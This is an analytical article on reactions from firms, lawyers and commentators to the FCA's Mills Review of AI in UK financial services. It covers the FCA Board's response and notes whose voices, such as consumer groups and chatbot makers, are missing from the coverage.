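In September, Caws and Tham (2026), two lawyers at Birketts, noted in *What the FCA's Mills review means for financial services* that the FCA was not proposing an AI rulebook, but they thought regulatory expectations would need to evolve as AI became more autonomous. Rundle complained in November about the FCA's examples of good practice. He wanted much the same clarity that Towner had asked for four months earlier.

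### Too slow or too fast?

The day after publication, Salem (2026) argued in a City AM opinion column, *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, that the regulator had left City firms to work out how its handbook applied to AI. Salem thought the FCA's preference for existing rules was understandable but "always going to collide with reality". He saw the Review as a significant change of tone.

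Salem's complaint about the past is well supported, since firms had been asking for clearer guidance for years. But he gave the FCA too much credit for changing, because the recommendations were Mills's and the Board had not adopted any of them at the time.

Financial advisers made a similar complaint. In *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?*, Goodwin (2026), who runs the advice firm Truly Independent, called the Review "tangible evidence of the FCA playing catch-up".

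In *Advice Without an Adviser*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) made the more serious charge that the FCA can see exactly what is happening "and is choosing patience". He based much of his case for urgency on the claim that 11 million British adults are ready to let AI make financial decisions for them. The survey behind that number doesn't support such a strong claim, because most of those people said only that they would "probably" use a hypothetical service. His claim that trust in these tools is growing faster than regulators can write rules is more plausible.

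Bharat Mistry of TrendAI thought no regulator could keep up with AI, so firms would have to build in safety themselves. He also made one of the few direct criticisms of the Review's content, saying it did not fully address synthetic identity fraud, in which a criminal might combine a real National Insurance number with an invented name, then use AI to produce convincing documents for a person who does not exist. Mills mentions synthetic identities, but mainly as one of several ways AI makes scams cheaper. TrendAI sells protection against such threats, but Mistry's point is a good one, because there may be no single victim to notice the fraud and report it.

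None of the 16 organisations in the round-ups said that the FCA was moving too fast, unsurprisingly, because Mills had asked for no new rules that would cost them money. UK Finance had warned against premature guidance in November 2025, before Mills started taking evidence. The later warnings about haste were aimed at firms. Sicsic (2026), who runs the consultancy Sicsic Advisory, told insurers in *Mills Review means AI governance is now a boardroom issue* that success with AI would not depend on moving fastest.

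### What changed after the summer

In July most firms wrote about what AI could do for customers. From August, published commentary focused more on who would be to blame when AI went wrong. Fatchett questioned whether AI companies were already breaking the law, Sicsic wrote about boards, and Rundle wrote about a gap in senior managers' accountability. One early exception was Chris Davies of Model Office, which sells compliance technology. He attended the launch and argued a week later that firms could not treat AI governance as an afterthought.

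This doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind, and Fidelity and Moneybox may still think what they thought on 6 July. The July comments were mostly short statements from companies and trade bodies that have to deal with the FCA for years to come. Many of the later pieces were opinion columns by lawyers and consultants, who win clients partly by pointing out risks.

The FCA's publications in October and November also gave people something more definite to criticise. In July Matthew Gregory, also of Norton Rose Fulbright, had expected "a substantial new phase of work" with potentially significant effects across retail finance. He was partly right, since the FCA later published its examples of good practice and its expectations for AI agents, but it presented most of its response as a continuation of existing work.

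### How the FCA responded

The FCA's Board discussed its first response on 25 June, before the Review came out. According to the minutes (FCA, 2026), it considered a high-level statement for the day of publication and left the final wording to its chair, Ashley Alder, and the chief executive, Nikhil Rathi.

In the statement, which the FCA published on 6 July, Alder said that Mills had anticipated the "fundamental change" that AI agents would bring. He credited the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime with helping the FCA keep pace, and mentioned its testing schemes and its own use of AI. Allan's "commitment to secure the perimeter" did not come from Alder, who mentioned neither the perimeter nor general-purpose chatbots, although they were the subject of Mills's first recommendation.

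The FCA responded more fully in Rusu's speech on 19 October, taking up every recommendation except the free public AI service. EconoTimes reported that the FCA also planned to test how firms were using AI. Professional Adviser described Rusu as a board member, but the June minutes list her as an executive director attending the meeting, so her speech was not in itself a Board decision. It may have reflected one, because the Board had planned to agree its response after the summer. It is unclear whether the Board formally voted on each recommendation.

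Absorbing the recommendations into existing work lets staff start at once and saves the FCA from setting up another programme. But it also makes progress harder to judge. If the FCA had already planned to expand its AI Lab, for example, an outsider could not easily tell how much of the expansion was due to the Mills Review.

Four days after Rusu's speech, Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) reported that Rathi thought the pace of AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse. Only concentration is central to the Review, because Mills had excluded wholesale markets. On 30 November Rathi (2026), in *Financial capability in a digital age*, addressed an event on people's ability to manage their money. The FCA had declined to create a public AI service meant to help people do this.

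The June Board meeting was the last for Mills and for Sam Woods, who had been a member for ten years. The Board had seen the draft, but both men would be gone when it was due to consider the recommendations after the summer, so Mills would not be there to argue his case. In the Review's foreword, writing as "an almost former regulator", Mills said that the question was no longer whether to allow AI but whom it would serve, and his answer was citizens.

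### Who is missing from the coverage

The four round-ups quote no consumer group or debt charity. Which? and Citizens Advice both sent Mills evidence, but they did so before he reported, so their submissions do not assess his recommendations. Citizens Advice told him that accurate and robust advice from AI tools could benefit consumers, though it was seeing answers that lacked nuance.

Towner, whose company sells customer service, made the fullest case for vulnerable customers in the round-ups. He warned of a two-tier system in which confident users do well while others get stuck in automated "doom-loops". The round-ups quoted no debt advisers, who could have described what happens to people who have already followed a chatbot's bad advice, and whether a free public service would have helped them. People who use AI for their finances appear only as percentages in surveys.

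No MP or Treasury minister appears in the round-ups either, though a House of Lords committee questioned the FCA in September.

The most important gap in the round-ups is the lack of any quote from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies behind the chatbots, although Mills's first recommendation is largely about their products. They may have preferred to speak to the FCA privately, and they had little to oppose because no new rules had been proposed. But they know things that the other participants can only guess at, such as how many people in the UK ask their chatbots which fund to buy. They could also say whether their chatbots would go on answering if the FCA gave them the duties that Byrnes wants. If OpenAI said that it would stop discussing named investments with UK users, Moneybox might still want equal standards, but everyone would have a better idea of what users would lose under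 them.
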